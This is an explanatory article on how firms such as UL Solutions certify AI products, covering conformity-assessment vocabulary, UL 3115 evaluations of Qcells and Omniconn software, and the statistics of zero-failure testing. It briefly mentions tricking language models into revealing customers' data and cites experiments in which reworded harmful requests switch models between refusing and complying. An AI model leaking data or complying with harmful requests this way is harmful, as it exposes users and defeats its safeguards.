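# How UL Solutions and Other Independent Firms Certify AI Systems

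## What certification is and who carries it out

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Firms such as UL Solutions in the United States, TÜV SÜD in Germany, BSI in Britain and SGS in Switzerland built their businesses on testing, inspecting and certifying goods such as electrical products, boilers and cargoes. They now also assess products that contain artificial intelligence (AI) and the organisations that build them. Their methods and terms come from that earlier work, and most can be explained using a household smoke alarm as an example.

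A certificate for a smoke alarm identifies the body that issued it, the model of alarm, the document containing the requirements, and the date. It means that the body found that the model met those requirements at that time. In the United States the document is usually UL 217, the *Standard for Smoke Alarms*. According to *About Us*, a history by UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit that publishes UL 217, the first edition appeared in 1976, and a 2022 update added requirements for telling cooking smoke from a house fire, because people take the batteries out of alarms that go off when they cook. An alarm could meet every requirement in the earlier text and still go off when someone fries food, and its certificate would be correct because the earlier text didn't require alarms to tell the difference.

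Under the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a certificate conveys assurance that a product fulfils the requirements, but that assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. The document is the standard reference for the field's vocabulary. Its publishers, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, issue standards for use worldwide.

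### From test to certificate

The general name for all this work is conformity assessment: any activity that shows whether something meets stated requirements. The answer can be no.

Testing determines a characteristic of the product by following a set procedure. A laboratory puts the smoke alarm in a chamber, feeds in smoke at a controlled rate and records how dense the smoke is when the alarm sounds. Inspection leaves more room for judgement. An inspector examines the alarm, or the line that makes it, and decides whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. In an audit, an auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. The auditor of an alarm factory might read the calibration records, interview the staff and check what happened to the last faulty batch. ISO/IEC allow for audits of products and services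 as well as organisations, though in ordinary use the word mostly refers to audits of organisations.

A certification body issues a certificate only after several other steps. Someone chooses the samples and documents to examine, and laboratory staff and inspectors produce results. A reviewer then considers whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient, and somebody decides whether the product has met the requirements. A test report is therefore not a certificate, even when every number in it is good, because it gives results only for the samples the laboratory received, and the laboratory can issue it without anyone having made a decision about the product as a whole.

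After issuing a certificate, the certification body repeats some of the checks to keep it valid, a process called surveillance. For a smoke alarm, this typically means visiting the factory to see whether the alarms now being made match the one the laboratory tested. If they do not, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Surveillance is easier for smoke alarms because an installed alarm stays the same, even if its maker changes a component in new ones.

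Assessments are also classified by who performs them. When the alarm's manufacturer tests it in its own laboratory and announces that it complies, the test is a first-party assessment and the announcement is a declaration. When a hotel chain tests a few alarms before ordering ten thousand, that is second-party assessment, because the chain has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the result. Strictly speaking, certification is always third-party.

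Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an assessment is still first-party if the manufacturer hires an outside consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. A firm counts as a third party if it is outside the manufacturer's control and has no interest in using the product, even if the manufacturer pays its whole fee. Manufacturers normally do pay the whole fee, which has led to a long-running argument about conflicts of interest.

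### Who does what

Certifying a smoke alarm involves at least five jobs, and more than one organisation does them. People often say that a product is "UL approved" or "ISO certified" as though a single organisation had done everything.

A standards organisation writes the requirements, usually through a committee of manufacturers, users, insurers, officials and laboratories. A laboratory tests the alarm. A certification body reviews the results and decides whether to issue a certificate. The laboratory often belongs to the same company as the certification body, but testing and deciding are separate steps. An accreditation body checks that both are competent and impartial for the kind of work they do. A legislature, regulator or city council may make the certificate compulsory. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a large customer requires it.

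ISO's only role in certification is to write the standards. Its public explainer, *Conformity assessment*, states that ISO does not provide certification and that anyone who wants a certificate must go to an outside body. An "ISO-certified" company is one that another firm has certified against an ISO standard.

Accreditation causes the most confusion because it looks like certification. An accreditation body examines the people who examined the smoke alarm, not the alarm itself. Its approval covers a named scope, such as testing fire-detection equipment to listed standards, so a laboratory accredited for electrical safety may have no accreditation for software. Britain has the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, and the United States has, among others, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The authority of such bodies can come from government, but ISO/IEC also list contracts and market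 acceptance as possible sources. Accreditation bodies check one another through peer assessment under international agreements, with no higher body inspecting them.

Accreditation bodies take their criteria from a family of international standards whose numbers begin with 17. According to ANSI's *ISO Management System vs Conformity Assessment Standards*, these standards set requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of assessing bodies. They contain no requirements for the products being assessed, such as smoke alarms or AI systems.

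| Activity | What it involves for the smoke alarm | Standard for the body that does it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | Measuring the alarm's response to smoke | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | Examining alarms or the line that makes them | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Product certification | Deciding that the model meets UL 217 and licensing a mark | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management system certification | Auditing how the manufacturer runs quality control | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
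| Accreditation | Assessing the bodies that do the work above | ISO/IEC 17011 |

A product certification body working to ISO/IEC 17065 must ensure that the testing it relies on meets the applicable parts of ISO/IEC 17025. It must also give the final certification decision to someone who took no part in the evaluation.

For AI, the important distinction in the table is between product certification and management system certification. A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to run an activity. A manufacturer can hold a valid certificate for its quality management and still produce a smoke alarm that fails UL 217, because the auditor examined how the company handles defects and did not test its alarms. Similarly, a certificate for how a company manages AI does not certify any model or product the company sells. A buyer who sees only the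 logo on a website can easily mistake one type of certification for the other.

### The three organisations called UL

UL is an example of how these roles fit together and can overlap. It began when William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector, went to Chicago to assess the fire risks of the 1893 World's Fair and proposed an electrical testing laboratory to the insurance men he met there. Two associations of fire insurers, the Chicago Underwriters Association and the Western Insurance Union, funded it. The laboratory ran its first test, on non-combustible insulation, on 24 March 1894. It issued its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. UL Standards & Engagement still publishes that standard, now in its 21st edition.

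For most of the next century a single nonprofit, Underwriters Laboratories, wrote standards, tested products and certified them. In 2012 it moved testing and certification into a for-profit company, UL LLC. In 2022 the enterprise adopted the current names of its three organizations (ANSI, *UL Enterprise Rebrands its Three Organizations*, 2022). UL Research Institutes is a nonprofit that studies safety risks. UL Standards & Engagement is a nonprofit that develops standards and campaigns for safety. UL Solutions is the commercial business, listed on the New York Stock Exchange since April 2024.

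UL Solutions is mainly a certifier. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of about $3.1 billion, of which 28% came from testing and evaluating products for certification. Ongoing certification services, which include factory inspections, follow-up audits, sample tests and the use of UL labels, brought in more, at 33%. Another 30% came from testing and other services that may not lead to a certificate, and 9% from software. The company has more than 80,000 customers. Those whose products pass may apply the UL Mark, the letters "UL" in a circle, but only while they continue to meet the programme's requirements.

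The three organisations are separate but linked. UL Research Institutes is the sole member of UL Standards & Engagement, which controls most of the votes in UL Solutions. The nonprofit that writes UL 217 therefore controls the company that charges manufacturers to test their products against it. The nonprofit also profits from the company's success. In December 2025, UL Solutions (2025) announced that the nonprofit was selling 12.5 million of its UL Solutions shares at $78 each, or about $975 million before costs. UL Solutions says it keeps its business separate from the work of the two nonprofits, but it warns investors that the arrangement may still lead to perceived conflicts of interest.

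A further overlap, which matters more for AI, is that UL Solutions also writes some requirements itself. It does so in outlines of investigation, which set requirements for technologies that no established UL standard yet covers. UL's *Product Glossary* states that UL LLC owns the content and copyright of an outline, and that an outline is not a consensus document and does not go through the development process for UL standards. That process is built on consensus among the interested parties.

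UL 217 and UL 3115 have similar numbers, but UL 217 is a consensus standard, while UL 3115, which UL Solutions uses to evaluate products with embedded AI, is an outline of investigation. ISO/IEC rules for conformity assessment allow the owner of a certification scheme to also carry out the assessments. This arrangement is useful because manufacturers want to sell products that no standards committee has considered yet. The drawback is that one company decides what the requirements are, tests against them and issues the certificate. Accreditation can show that the company applies its requirements competently, but it is much weaker evidence that they are the right requirements.

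Some of UL's consensus standards cover AI. UL 4600 applies to autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without a human driver. It uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The third edition, in 2023, extended the standard to self-driving lorries.

### Why a private mark has force

UL Solutions is a private company with no regulatory authority. Its mark matters because others, some with legal powers, refuse products that lack it or a competitor's equivalent.

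Insurers were the first to demand certification, because they paid for fire damage. Building codes followed. The International Residential Code, a model code that most American states adopt in some form, requires smoke alarms that a laboratory has listed as complying with UL 217, so a builder who fits an uncertified alarm risks failing inspection. Many large retailers also ask suppliers for test reports or a recognised mark, partly to protect themselves if a product they sold causes a house fire. These demands give manufacturers a strong reason to certify their products even where no statute requires them to.

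Governments sometimes take standards drafted by private committees and make them legally binding, with penalties for violations. UL Standards & Engagement cites a March 2023 New York City law, passed after a series of battery fires, that bars sellers from offering electric bicycles and similar devices unless a laboratory has tested and certified them to the applicable UL standards. That same year, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission made UL 4200A mandatory for consumer products that contain button batteries. The standard is meant to keep small children from swallowing the batteries.

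The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, runs the most developed American example. Its rules require independent approval for 39 types of product used at work, including many kinds of electrical equipment. With limited exceptions, the approval must come from a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, which, despite the name, must be able to certify products as well as test them. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates the regulations to 1988 and the first recognition of a laboratory to 1989.

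OSHA has authority only over employers, so it does not require manufacturers to certify anything. But its inspectors may look for the certification mark on equipment in a workshop and fine the employer if it is missing. Employers therefore buy marked equipment, and manufacturers who want to sell to them pay a laboratory to certify their products.

OSHA does not write the test standards. The regulation behind the programme, *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, defines a suitable standard as one that provides an adequate level of safety, keeps up with national codes, and comes from a process open to the views of industry, users, consumers, government and other experts. Certain standards designated by ANSI or published by the testing-standards body ASTM also qualify. If a laboratory wants to use any other standard, a senior Labor Department official must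 first judge whether it provides enough safety.

The laboratories themselves must have trained staff, proper equipment and written procedures. They must inspect production at factories, check in the field that nobody is misusing their mark, and handle complaints fairly. They must also be "completely independent" of the manufacturers whose products they test and of the employers who use those products. OSHA publishes its preliminary finding on each applicant, takes comments for 30 days, audits the laboratories it recognises and makes them apply for renewal every five years. It treats every laboratory recognised for a given standard as capable of certifying to it and does not rank them, so a manufacturer can get quotes from several and choose on price or speed.

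This programme has no counterpart for AI. Its 39 product types are categories of physical equipment and do not include AI software. A machine with a built-in AI model may well need a recognised laboratory's mark before an employer can use it, but the mark will cover electric shock and fire, not the quality of the model's advice. Demand for AI certificates in the United States therefore has to come mostly from customers, insurers and developers who want to reassure people. UL Solutions' *Decoder Podcast* (2026), an account of an interview with the company's chief executive, Jennifer Scanlon, presents independent certification as a way for manufacturers, regulators, insurers and consumers to gain confidence in a product. That fairly describes what UL did for wiring, where insurers and inspectors backed the mark. Most of that backing does not yet exist for AI.

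### The main firms in AI certification

Most companies now selling AI assessments come from the same testing, inspection and certification industry, and much of their AI work so far has been auditing management systems.

- UL Solutions, based in Northbrook, Illinois, evaluates products with embedded AI under UL 3115.
- TÜV SÜD, based in Munich and descended from a nineteenth-century association for inspecting steam boilers, certifies AI management systems and is also a notified body, meaning one that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments required by EU law.
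- BSI is Britain's national standards body as well as a commercial certifier, and it offers certification of AI management systems.
- SGS, based in Geneva, began by inspecting grain shipments, is now among the largest firms in the industry, and audits AI management systems.
- DNV, a Norwegian firm that grew out of ship classification, certifies management systems and has published its own recommended practice for the assurance of AI-enabled systems.
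- Bureau Veritas, a French firm with similar origins in shipping, audits AI management systems alongside its older work on quality and information security.
- Intertek, based in London, competes directly with UL Solutions for American electrical certification through its ETL mark and sells AI assurance services.
- Schellman, an American firm that specialises in auditing software and cloud companies, certifies their AI management systems.

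## How UL Solutions evaluates an AI product under UL 3115

UL Solutions uses UL 3115, *Outline of Investigation for Safety of AI-Based Products*, to decide whether a product containing AI qualifies for a UL certificate of AI safety. According to UL Solutions (2025), the outline came out on 31 October 2025, and three days later the company announced a certification service based on it.

UL Solutions announced the first two certificates in March 2026. One went to Omniconn, a company in the United Arab Emirates, for software that runs buildings. The other went to Qcells, a solar and energy storage company owned by the South Korean group Hanwha, for part of its software for managing electricity in data centres. The fullest public account of an evaluation is UL Solutions' case study of the Qcells evaluation, *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component*.

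The Qcells software uses weather forecasts, electricity prices, predictions of how much power the building will need, and live equipment readings to plan energy use over a set period. An operator must review and approve the plan before the equipment acts on it. The software logs what it recommended, why, and what happened afterwards.

### Who wrote the requirements

Jennifer Scanlon, the chief executive of UL Solutions, says the company starts work on an outline of investigation by having its engineers and scientists ask customers what worries them, then work out what else should worry them (Brady, 2026, *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap*). For AI products, the questions included how transparent the algorithm is, how much bias it contains, whether its training data is true, how a company would remove false data from what a model learns, and what final check a human makes.

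Companies that might later buy a certificate therefore helped shape the requirements. Manufacturers also help shape consensus standards, because they sit on the committees, but those standards differ in who else has a say. At UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), the nonprofit that publishes UL's consensus standards, a technical committee must approve every new standard and every revision. Only committee members vote, but ULSE (2026) says that anyone, anywhere, can get involved at no cost, and that people without a vote can submit proposals, attend meetings and comment on drafts. The procedures in ULSE (2025) also allow appeals over how the committee or ULSE handled a document, and over safety issues.

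UL Solutions makes the decision on an outline itself. Outsiders may still see a draft, because UL can circulate new outlines and changes to old ones through its online proposal system.

UL numbers outlines of investigation and standards in the same series. Its catalogue, UL's *What's New*, lists UL 2703, a standard for the frames that hold solar panels, directly above UL 2703A, an outline for the flashing around rooftop panels. UL 3115 is one company's outline, although Omniconn's announcement of its certificate, carried by Zawya, calls it "a new international standard". UL Solutions does offer certification against it internationally.

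The advantage of an outline is that UL can update it quickly. In *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview UL Solutions published on 14 May, its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said this was critically important in a field that moves as fast as AI. If somebody finds a new way to trick language models into revealing customers' data, UL can add a requirement without waiting for a committee to meet, vote and answer comments.

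That speed probably has greater drawbacks for UL 3115 than for an outline about roof flashing. Engineers broadly agree on what a leak is, but not on how much bias is too much or how well a person must understand a recommendation before approving it, and part of the disagreement is about values. On a consensus committee, people with different interests would have to debate these questions and reach agreement. UL Solutions can decide them alone, and it sells certificates to the companies that must meet the resulting requirements.

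That may change. In the May interview Slone said only that "something like UL 3115" might eventually become a UL standard, but ULSE was already close to forming a committee. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for consumer goods, announced on 1 June that its staff would attend an online meeting of Technical Committee 3115 on 9 June. According to CPSC's *UL 3115* (2026), ULSE had requested the hour-long meeting, which would cover an overview of the document, questions and "other kickoff activities".

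The notice uses the title "Standard for Safety of AI-Based Products", but the committee is only at its kickoff meeting and has not yet approved a standard. In July, UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026) still called UL 3115 an outline of investigation and mentioned no new edition. The CPSC's notice describes the event as a voluntary standards meeting, and the presence of its staff does not mean that the commission endorses the text, although it has made a UL standard mandatory before, for products with button batteries.

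### What UL 3115 covers

UL 3115 covers a wide range of products, and the AI can be a digital product by itself or part of a physical one. UL Solutions' customer page, *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, gives as examples software that detects faults in machinery, AI-based safety functions in circuit breakers, heating and cooling controls, object recognition systems, and customer-service applications built on large language models. In her interview with Brady, Scanlon gave the example of AI in children's toys.

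UL calls the outline "horizontal", meaning that it deals with one concern across many kinds of product. UL intends customers to use it alongside "vertical" standards such as UL 217, which each deal with one kind of product. If a smoke alarm used a trained model to tell burnt toast from a house fire, it would still have to meet UL 217, including the smoke chamber tests and their limits. Under UL 3115, UL would also ask about the model, such as what data the manufacturer trained it on and how it responds to smoke unlike anything in that data.

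UL groups the requirements into three pillars, with two further topics that cut across them.

| Pillar | Topics | An example of a question for energy software |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Robustness and reliability; risk management; quality management; AI-based functional safety | Does it still produce a usable plan when a sensor fails? |
| Ethical | Fairness and bias; data privacy and protection | Who can see the data centre's operating records? |
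| Governance | Data collection and analysis; documentation and reporting; life cycle management | Who approves a new version before it goes live? |
| Ethical and governance | Control and oversight | Can an operator reject a plan or override the software? |
| All three | Transparency and explainability | Can an operator find out why the software recommended something? |

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly to its inputs. Scanlon gave the example of a car, where turning on the radio should not trigger the brakes. UL has worked on functional safety in ordinary software for years, but fairness is less familiar to a firm whose early work was testing wiring and fire doors.

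Some of these topics hardly apply to some products. A customer-service application might work less well for customers who write in certain dialects, so fairness could take up much of its evaluation. Fairness seems barely relevant to software that schedules batteries. Two products can therefore carry the same mark after quite different evaluations, so a buyer needs to know which requirements UL applied as well as whether the product met them.

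The topics in the table, the stages of the evaluation and UL's contract terms are public, but the requirements are in a text that UL sells. Readers can't learn from the topic list what counts as robust, what the stress tests consist of, or how bad a result has to be for a product to fail. ULSE lets registered users view its current standards online for free, but UL 3115 belongs to UL Solutions. If the new committee turns it into a ULSE standard, anyone with a free account should be able to read the requirements.

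UL Solutions says that the outline aligns with guidance from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and from the engineering body IEEE, and that it refers to the European Union's AI Act and data protection law. A UL 3115 certificate still does not prove that a product complies with either law.

UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* distinguishes a UL 3115 certificate from three things that are easily confused with it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, not for individual products. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives organisations voluntary guidance. Marketing Claim Verification, another UL service, checks particular claims a manufacturer makes about its AI's reproducibility, data privacy or model transparency. A product can have a verified claim without having been evaluated under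 UL 3115.

### From the first meeting to the UL Mark

UL describes the evaluation as a series of stages, which it says "may" all form part of a given project. The evaluation begins with meetings in which UL and the customer agree on the scope, the intended use and the functions that rely on AI. UL then determines which requirements apply and where the product's boundaries lie.

UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (20 February 2026) allow UL alone to identify the requirements. These may include its own outlines as well as local, regional or international standards. If no criteria exist for a product, UL can write some, and the terms require only that it do so in line with the professional standards that certification organisations generally follow.

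The boundary matters in the Qcells case because UL certified only one component of the energy management system. UL Solutions (2026) describes this inconsistently in its announcement, saying in one paragraph that the certificate went to "the Qcells Energy Management System" and in another that Qcells earned it for an "AI-based optimization agent" in that system. The case study reports the result for an AI-based control component, although it also calls this the first energy management system of its kind to be assessed. Hanwha, the parent company of Qcells, says in *Qcells achieves an industry-first safety benchmark for AI energy management* (2026) that the certificate covers a component. Brady's article, published a week after the announcement, lists the entire system as certified, so the broader version has already spread.

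Besides that component, the system a data centre buys includes a standard way of describing the centre's equipment, a "digital twin" (a computer model of the facility, updated with live readings), and software that lets devices from different makers work together. UL's public account doesn't show which of these, if any, fall inside the boundary. If the digital twin lay outside it and fell behind the real equipment, the certified component could produce a plan that suited the centre's earlier state but not its current one. More generally, UL's contract provides that certification of one product does not extend to another that incorporates it. The same clause limits the certificate to AI safety, so Omniconn's certificate for a platform that connects to fire panels is no evidence that the fire panels work.

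Next, the customer provides the design documents, process documents, development procedures, code review and performance demonstrations listed in the terms. If other companies helped design, develop or deploy the product, the customer must direct them to cooperate with UL too. That could be difficult for a small firm selling a customer-service application that runs on another company's language model, since it may have little power to make a large developer open its records.

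UL's assessors mapped the documents from Qcells to the requirements of UL 3115. Mapping means taking the requirements one at a time and finding the evidence for each. For a requirement about human control, the evidence might include a design document showing where the approval step sits, a test record showing that equipment stays idle without approval, and a procedure naming the people who may approve a plan. This method reveals gaps in the evidence quickly, but it is less useful for finding a hazard that the customer missed and the requirements don't cover.

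The assessors also need to know what the product is supposed to do before they can judge the evidence. For Qcells, UL Solutions determined the intended behaviour from the system's documented architecture, design walkthroughs, Qcells' own risk assessment, and the requirements on acceptable risk. Starting from the manufacturer's account makes sense because nobody else knows the product as well, but it also means that Qcells supplied some of the criteria for judging its own product. If its risk assessment left out a serious failure, somebody at UL Solutions had to notice the omission.

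In the next stages, assessors examine the user interface and the controls that let a person stop or override the AI, and they review how the company manages quality and risk. At Qcells, they also audited whether staff on the project followed the documented processes, because a document review alone would have trouble showing this. The contract allows UL's staff to visit sites with or without notice, speak to qualified personnel and copy records. It also bars the customer from making them sign a further confidentiality agreement when they arrive.

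Assessors then review the design and the test evidence, including cybersecurity evidence where relevant. The Qcells case study lists tests that Qcells ran itself, stress tests defined in UL 3115, and product demonstrations, some of which showed how the software behaves when something goes wrong. A stress test puts a system under unusually hard conditions. For energy software, these might include sudden price swings or missing sensor readings, but UL hasn't said which conditions it used.

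Throughout, UL looked at four features of human oversight: the approval gate, the explanation that comes with each recommendation, the audit trail, and the ability to roll back a change and restore an earlier state. The approval gate probably does the most for safety, because an operator who spots a bad plan can stop it before it does any harm. The system's safety then depends on how often operators spot bad plans, including at three in the morning or after approving two hundred good ones in a row. The case study mentions no test of this. The press release calls both certified products "autonomous AI systems", but by UL's own description the Qcells component makes recommendations for people to approve.

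After the assessment, UL reports its findings. The customer can fix problems, with what UL calls "remediation support", and UL then decides whether to certify the product. If it does, the customer receives a certificate and a report that sets out the assessment and the criteria. The report is more useful to a buyer than the certificate, since it should show what UL examined and what was outside the scope.

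The certificate does not by itself give the customer the right to use the UL Mark. UL grants that right separately, in writing, and can revoke it. The contract allows a customer to refer to UL in promotional material, but not to state or imply that UL is "endorsing or certifying the Product". UL presumably wants to stop customers from presenting a certificate as a guarantee, but as written, the restriction forbids them to say that UL certified their product, even though UL's own press release announces "the first certifications for products powered by artificial intelligence".

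It is also unclear whether any accreditation body has checked how UL does this work. The contract lets accreditors observe an assessment, which suggests that UL expects to need them at some point. UL does not claim in the contract or on its customer page that UL 3115 is within its accredited scope, and accreditation for its other product certification would not cover UL 3115. A buyer who cares about this can ask UL which body, if any, has accredited the scheme, and request a copy of the scope.

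### Does UL test the product?

UL Solutions and its customer have given different accounts of the evidence behind these certificates. In the May interview, Slone said UL was delivering the service "entirely through document review" and that "physical testing is not taking place". But a few answers later he said "we test how a system responds under different conditions".

| Account | Date | Evidence described |
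|---|---|---|
| UL Solutions, contract terms | 20 February 2026 | Documents, code review, demonstrations |
| Hanwha, on Qcells | 23 March 2026 | UL evaluated the system using simulated data centre scenarios |
| UL Solutions, interview with Slone | 14 May 2026 | Document review only; also "we test" |
| UL Solutions, Qcells case study | Undated | Documents, an audit, witnessed demonstrations, customer-performed tests, stress tests |
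| UL Solutions, page for customers | Undated | Review of "design and testing evidence" |

Much of this is consistent. At a firm like UL, physical testing usually means heating, dropping or overloading equipment in a laboratory. The Qcells system runs in the cloud, so UL could truthfully say that it did no physical testing even if it stress-tested the software. Hanwha's account also fits if Qcells ran the simulated scenarios and UL's assessors watched them or read the results. The case study suggests this, since it mentions both witnessing and tests performed by the customer. When Slone said "we test", he may have meant that UL checks other people's tests, which is how the page for customers describes that stage.

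The word "entirely" is harder to explain, because watching a demonstration and checking whether staff follow their own procedures are not document review. The service may have changed after the Qcells evaluation, as Slone said he was describing its "current form". If so, later customers may get a lighter evaluation than Qcells did. Or Slone may have overstated the contrast with UL's laboratories. The public accounts don't settle which explanation is right, and both of the conflicting accounts come from UL.

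It is also unclear who ran the stress tests. The case study lists them among UL's "evaluation activities", but the same list includes Qcells's own tests. UL has not said how many scenarios anyone ran, what went wrong in them, or whether UL chose any that Qcells had not prepared for. Until someone publishes the number of runs, readers can't judge whether there were enough to support a statistical claim of reliability.

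Most likely, Qcells produced most of the evidence, and UL checked it against the outline and watched some of the tests and demonstrations. This review has some value because an assessor who knows the subject can find gaps in a test plan, ask to see a demonstration again with a different fault, and refuse to sign. But most people who see the UL Mark picture a laboratory running the tests itself, as it does when its staff control the smoke in a smoke alarm test. A customer who runs the demonstration has much more influence over what the assessor sees.

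UL's publicity doesn't make clear how far the evaluation relies on testing rather than documents. The headline on its March press release refers to an "AI Safety Testing Service". In May its chief scientist described a service that ran on documents, but in July the company described UL 3115 as a way to evaluate how AI behaves in real-world operating conditions. Hanwha went further and presented the certificate as a response to the lack of any industry-standard check on how such systems behave in real operation, though by its own account UL used simulated scenarios.

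### Keeping the certificate

A UL 3115 certificate expires automatically after three years. Slone said that even a new certificate shows only that the product met defined requirements at a particular time, in a specific version and for a specific use, and that it does not imply the technology is free of risk or permanently approved.

UL conducts surveillance once a year and charges for it separately. Under the contract, UL uses surveillance to confirm that the customer has adequate processes and procedures for keeping the product in conformity. The customer must also show how it uses the UL Mark. The terms do not require UL to repeat the stress tests each year, so the yearly visit may be more an audit of the company than a new assessment of the software. Unlike an inspector at a smoke alarm factory, a person checking software must first establish which version is running and how it differs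 from the one UL assessed.

The contract requires the customer to tell UL "whenever a change is made to the Product". The customer must also report other changes that could affect conformity, such as a new owner or a new way of developing the software. UL decides whether a change needs further assessment, which the customer pays for. If the customer doesn't report a change, the certificate is no longer valid.

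This rule is stricter than it looks because it sets no minimum size for a change. Read literally, it requires a customer to write to UL after every bug fix. Software companies may release changes every week, and UL's launch announcement described products that learn and improve by themselves or through wireless updates. The company that built a customer-service application might not even know that its supplier had altered the underlying language model. UL and its customers have presumably agreed on a workable idea of what counts as a change, but the public terms don't contain one, and the value of a certificate two years after issue depends heavily on it.

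Some other duties come from consumer product safety. A customer must promptly tell UL if it reports a possible hazard to a government agency, if the product stops meeting the requirements, or if it learns that the product could create a substantial hazard for users. It must also keep a record of every complaint and show it to UL on request. For AI products, these records could be more informative than the original evaluation because they come from real use, but UL depends on the customer to collect and share them.

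UL can withdraw a certificate early if, for example, the customer fails a surveillance audit, misuses the mark, changes the product without telling UL, or stops producing it. A certificate can also lapse because the requirements change. When UL revises them, it sets a date by which customers must stop using the old certificate, and they may have to pay for another assessment to stay certified. Slone presented quick revision as an advantage of the outline, but it can add costs for companies that have already passed. Qcells and Omniconn may need another assessment before their three years are up if the ULSE committee produces a standard that differs much from the outline.

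A company must recertify after three years to stay certified. Slone stressed the importance of recertification for systems that change over time, but the terms don't specify whether it requires a full new evaluation or a shorter process. No certificate is three years old yet, so there are no past recertifications to show which it is.

Brady's article of 19 March 2026 gives the last published count of certified products, which is two. UL's undated page for customers names only Qcells and Omniconn, and its July article on AI safety mentions no further certificates. UL may have certified more products since then without announcing them. For comparison, the UL Mark goes on about 22 billion products a year.

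## What testing can establish about an AI system

A laboratory tests only a few smoke alarms before the manufacturer sells millions of the same model. Engineers call this type testing, because the tested units represent the whole type. It works because units from one production line are nearly identical, and inspectors can check at the factory that they stay that way. Engineers can also use physics to predict much of what the laboratory doesn't test. For example, an alarm that sounds at one density of smoke will almost certainly sound at a slightly higher density. Decades of house fires have also shown engineers how alarms tend to fail, so a standard can include a test for each known hazard.

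Software meets one of these conditions better than hardware does, since every copy of a model is identical. But a learned system, which gets its behaviour from training data instead of rules written by a programmer, does not meet the others. A correct response to one input is weak evidence of a correct response to a similar one. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) compares such a system to a knife that its maker trained on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons, but that fails on one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and hardly works outside the kitchen. Language models have a similar weakness. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

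It is also impossible to write down everything the system should do. UL 217 can specify how dense smoke may get before an alarm must sound, but nobody can specify every correct response for a customer-service application, because customers can type anything and many questions have several acceptable answers. The conditions of use may also differ from the test conditions, either from the start or because they change later. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on how the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA audits AI, describes a typical mistake: training and testing a system only on data from German-speaking countries and then using it across Europe.

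Testers can draw cases at random from real use and count how often an AI system fails, much as a drug trial measures how often a drug works without fully explaining why. They can't infer from a few inputs how the system will handle each of the others.

### How many clean tests are enough?

If a product fails in a fraction p of its uses, its chance of passing n independent, randomly drawn tests is (1 − p)^n. A product that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 such tests without a failure, so 100 passes are poor evidence that a product's failure rate is below 1%.

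To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tests that a product this bad would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a product fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 independent trials without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. For small limits, the number of trials is about three divided by the limit, expressed as a decimal. The 95% means that a product whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test no more than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a particular product is safe.

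Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use the same formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-service tills. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the software must flag about 60 under-age faces without missing any. The number rises to about 600 for a rate below 0.5% and 1,500 for 0.2%. They also mention an engineering study that argued 14 runs were enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula would require 22, so the smaller number must rest on a further assumption or knowledge about the equipment.

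A test that allows no failures can reject good products as well as bad ones. A product that fails 0.05% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. The tester can allow one failure and run more tests, but must decide this before seeing the results. For a limit of 1%, allowing one failure raises the number of tests required from 299 to 473.

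| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure allowed | Failures a year at that rate, in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001% | About 30 million | About 47 million | 1 |

The last column shows why 99.9% reliability can be less reassuring than it sounds. A product used ten million times a year could pass 2,995 tests without a failure and still fail nearly 10,000 times a year, or about 27 times a day. That figure is an upper bound, and the true number may be much lower. Ten thousand failures a year may be tolerable if each gives a customer the wrong opening hours, but not if each gives a patient the wrong dose. To lower the upper bound to one failure a year, the tester would need about 30 million tests without a failure, which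 is three years' worth of use.

Larger tests can allow more failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) works through the example of a system that recognises stop signs. To show with 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.2% of them, the system must miss fewer than 149 in 100,000 images. A system that misses exactly 0.2% would miss about 200, but the limit is lower because a worse system could miss fewer than 200 by luck.

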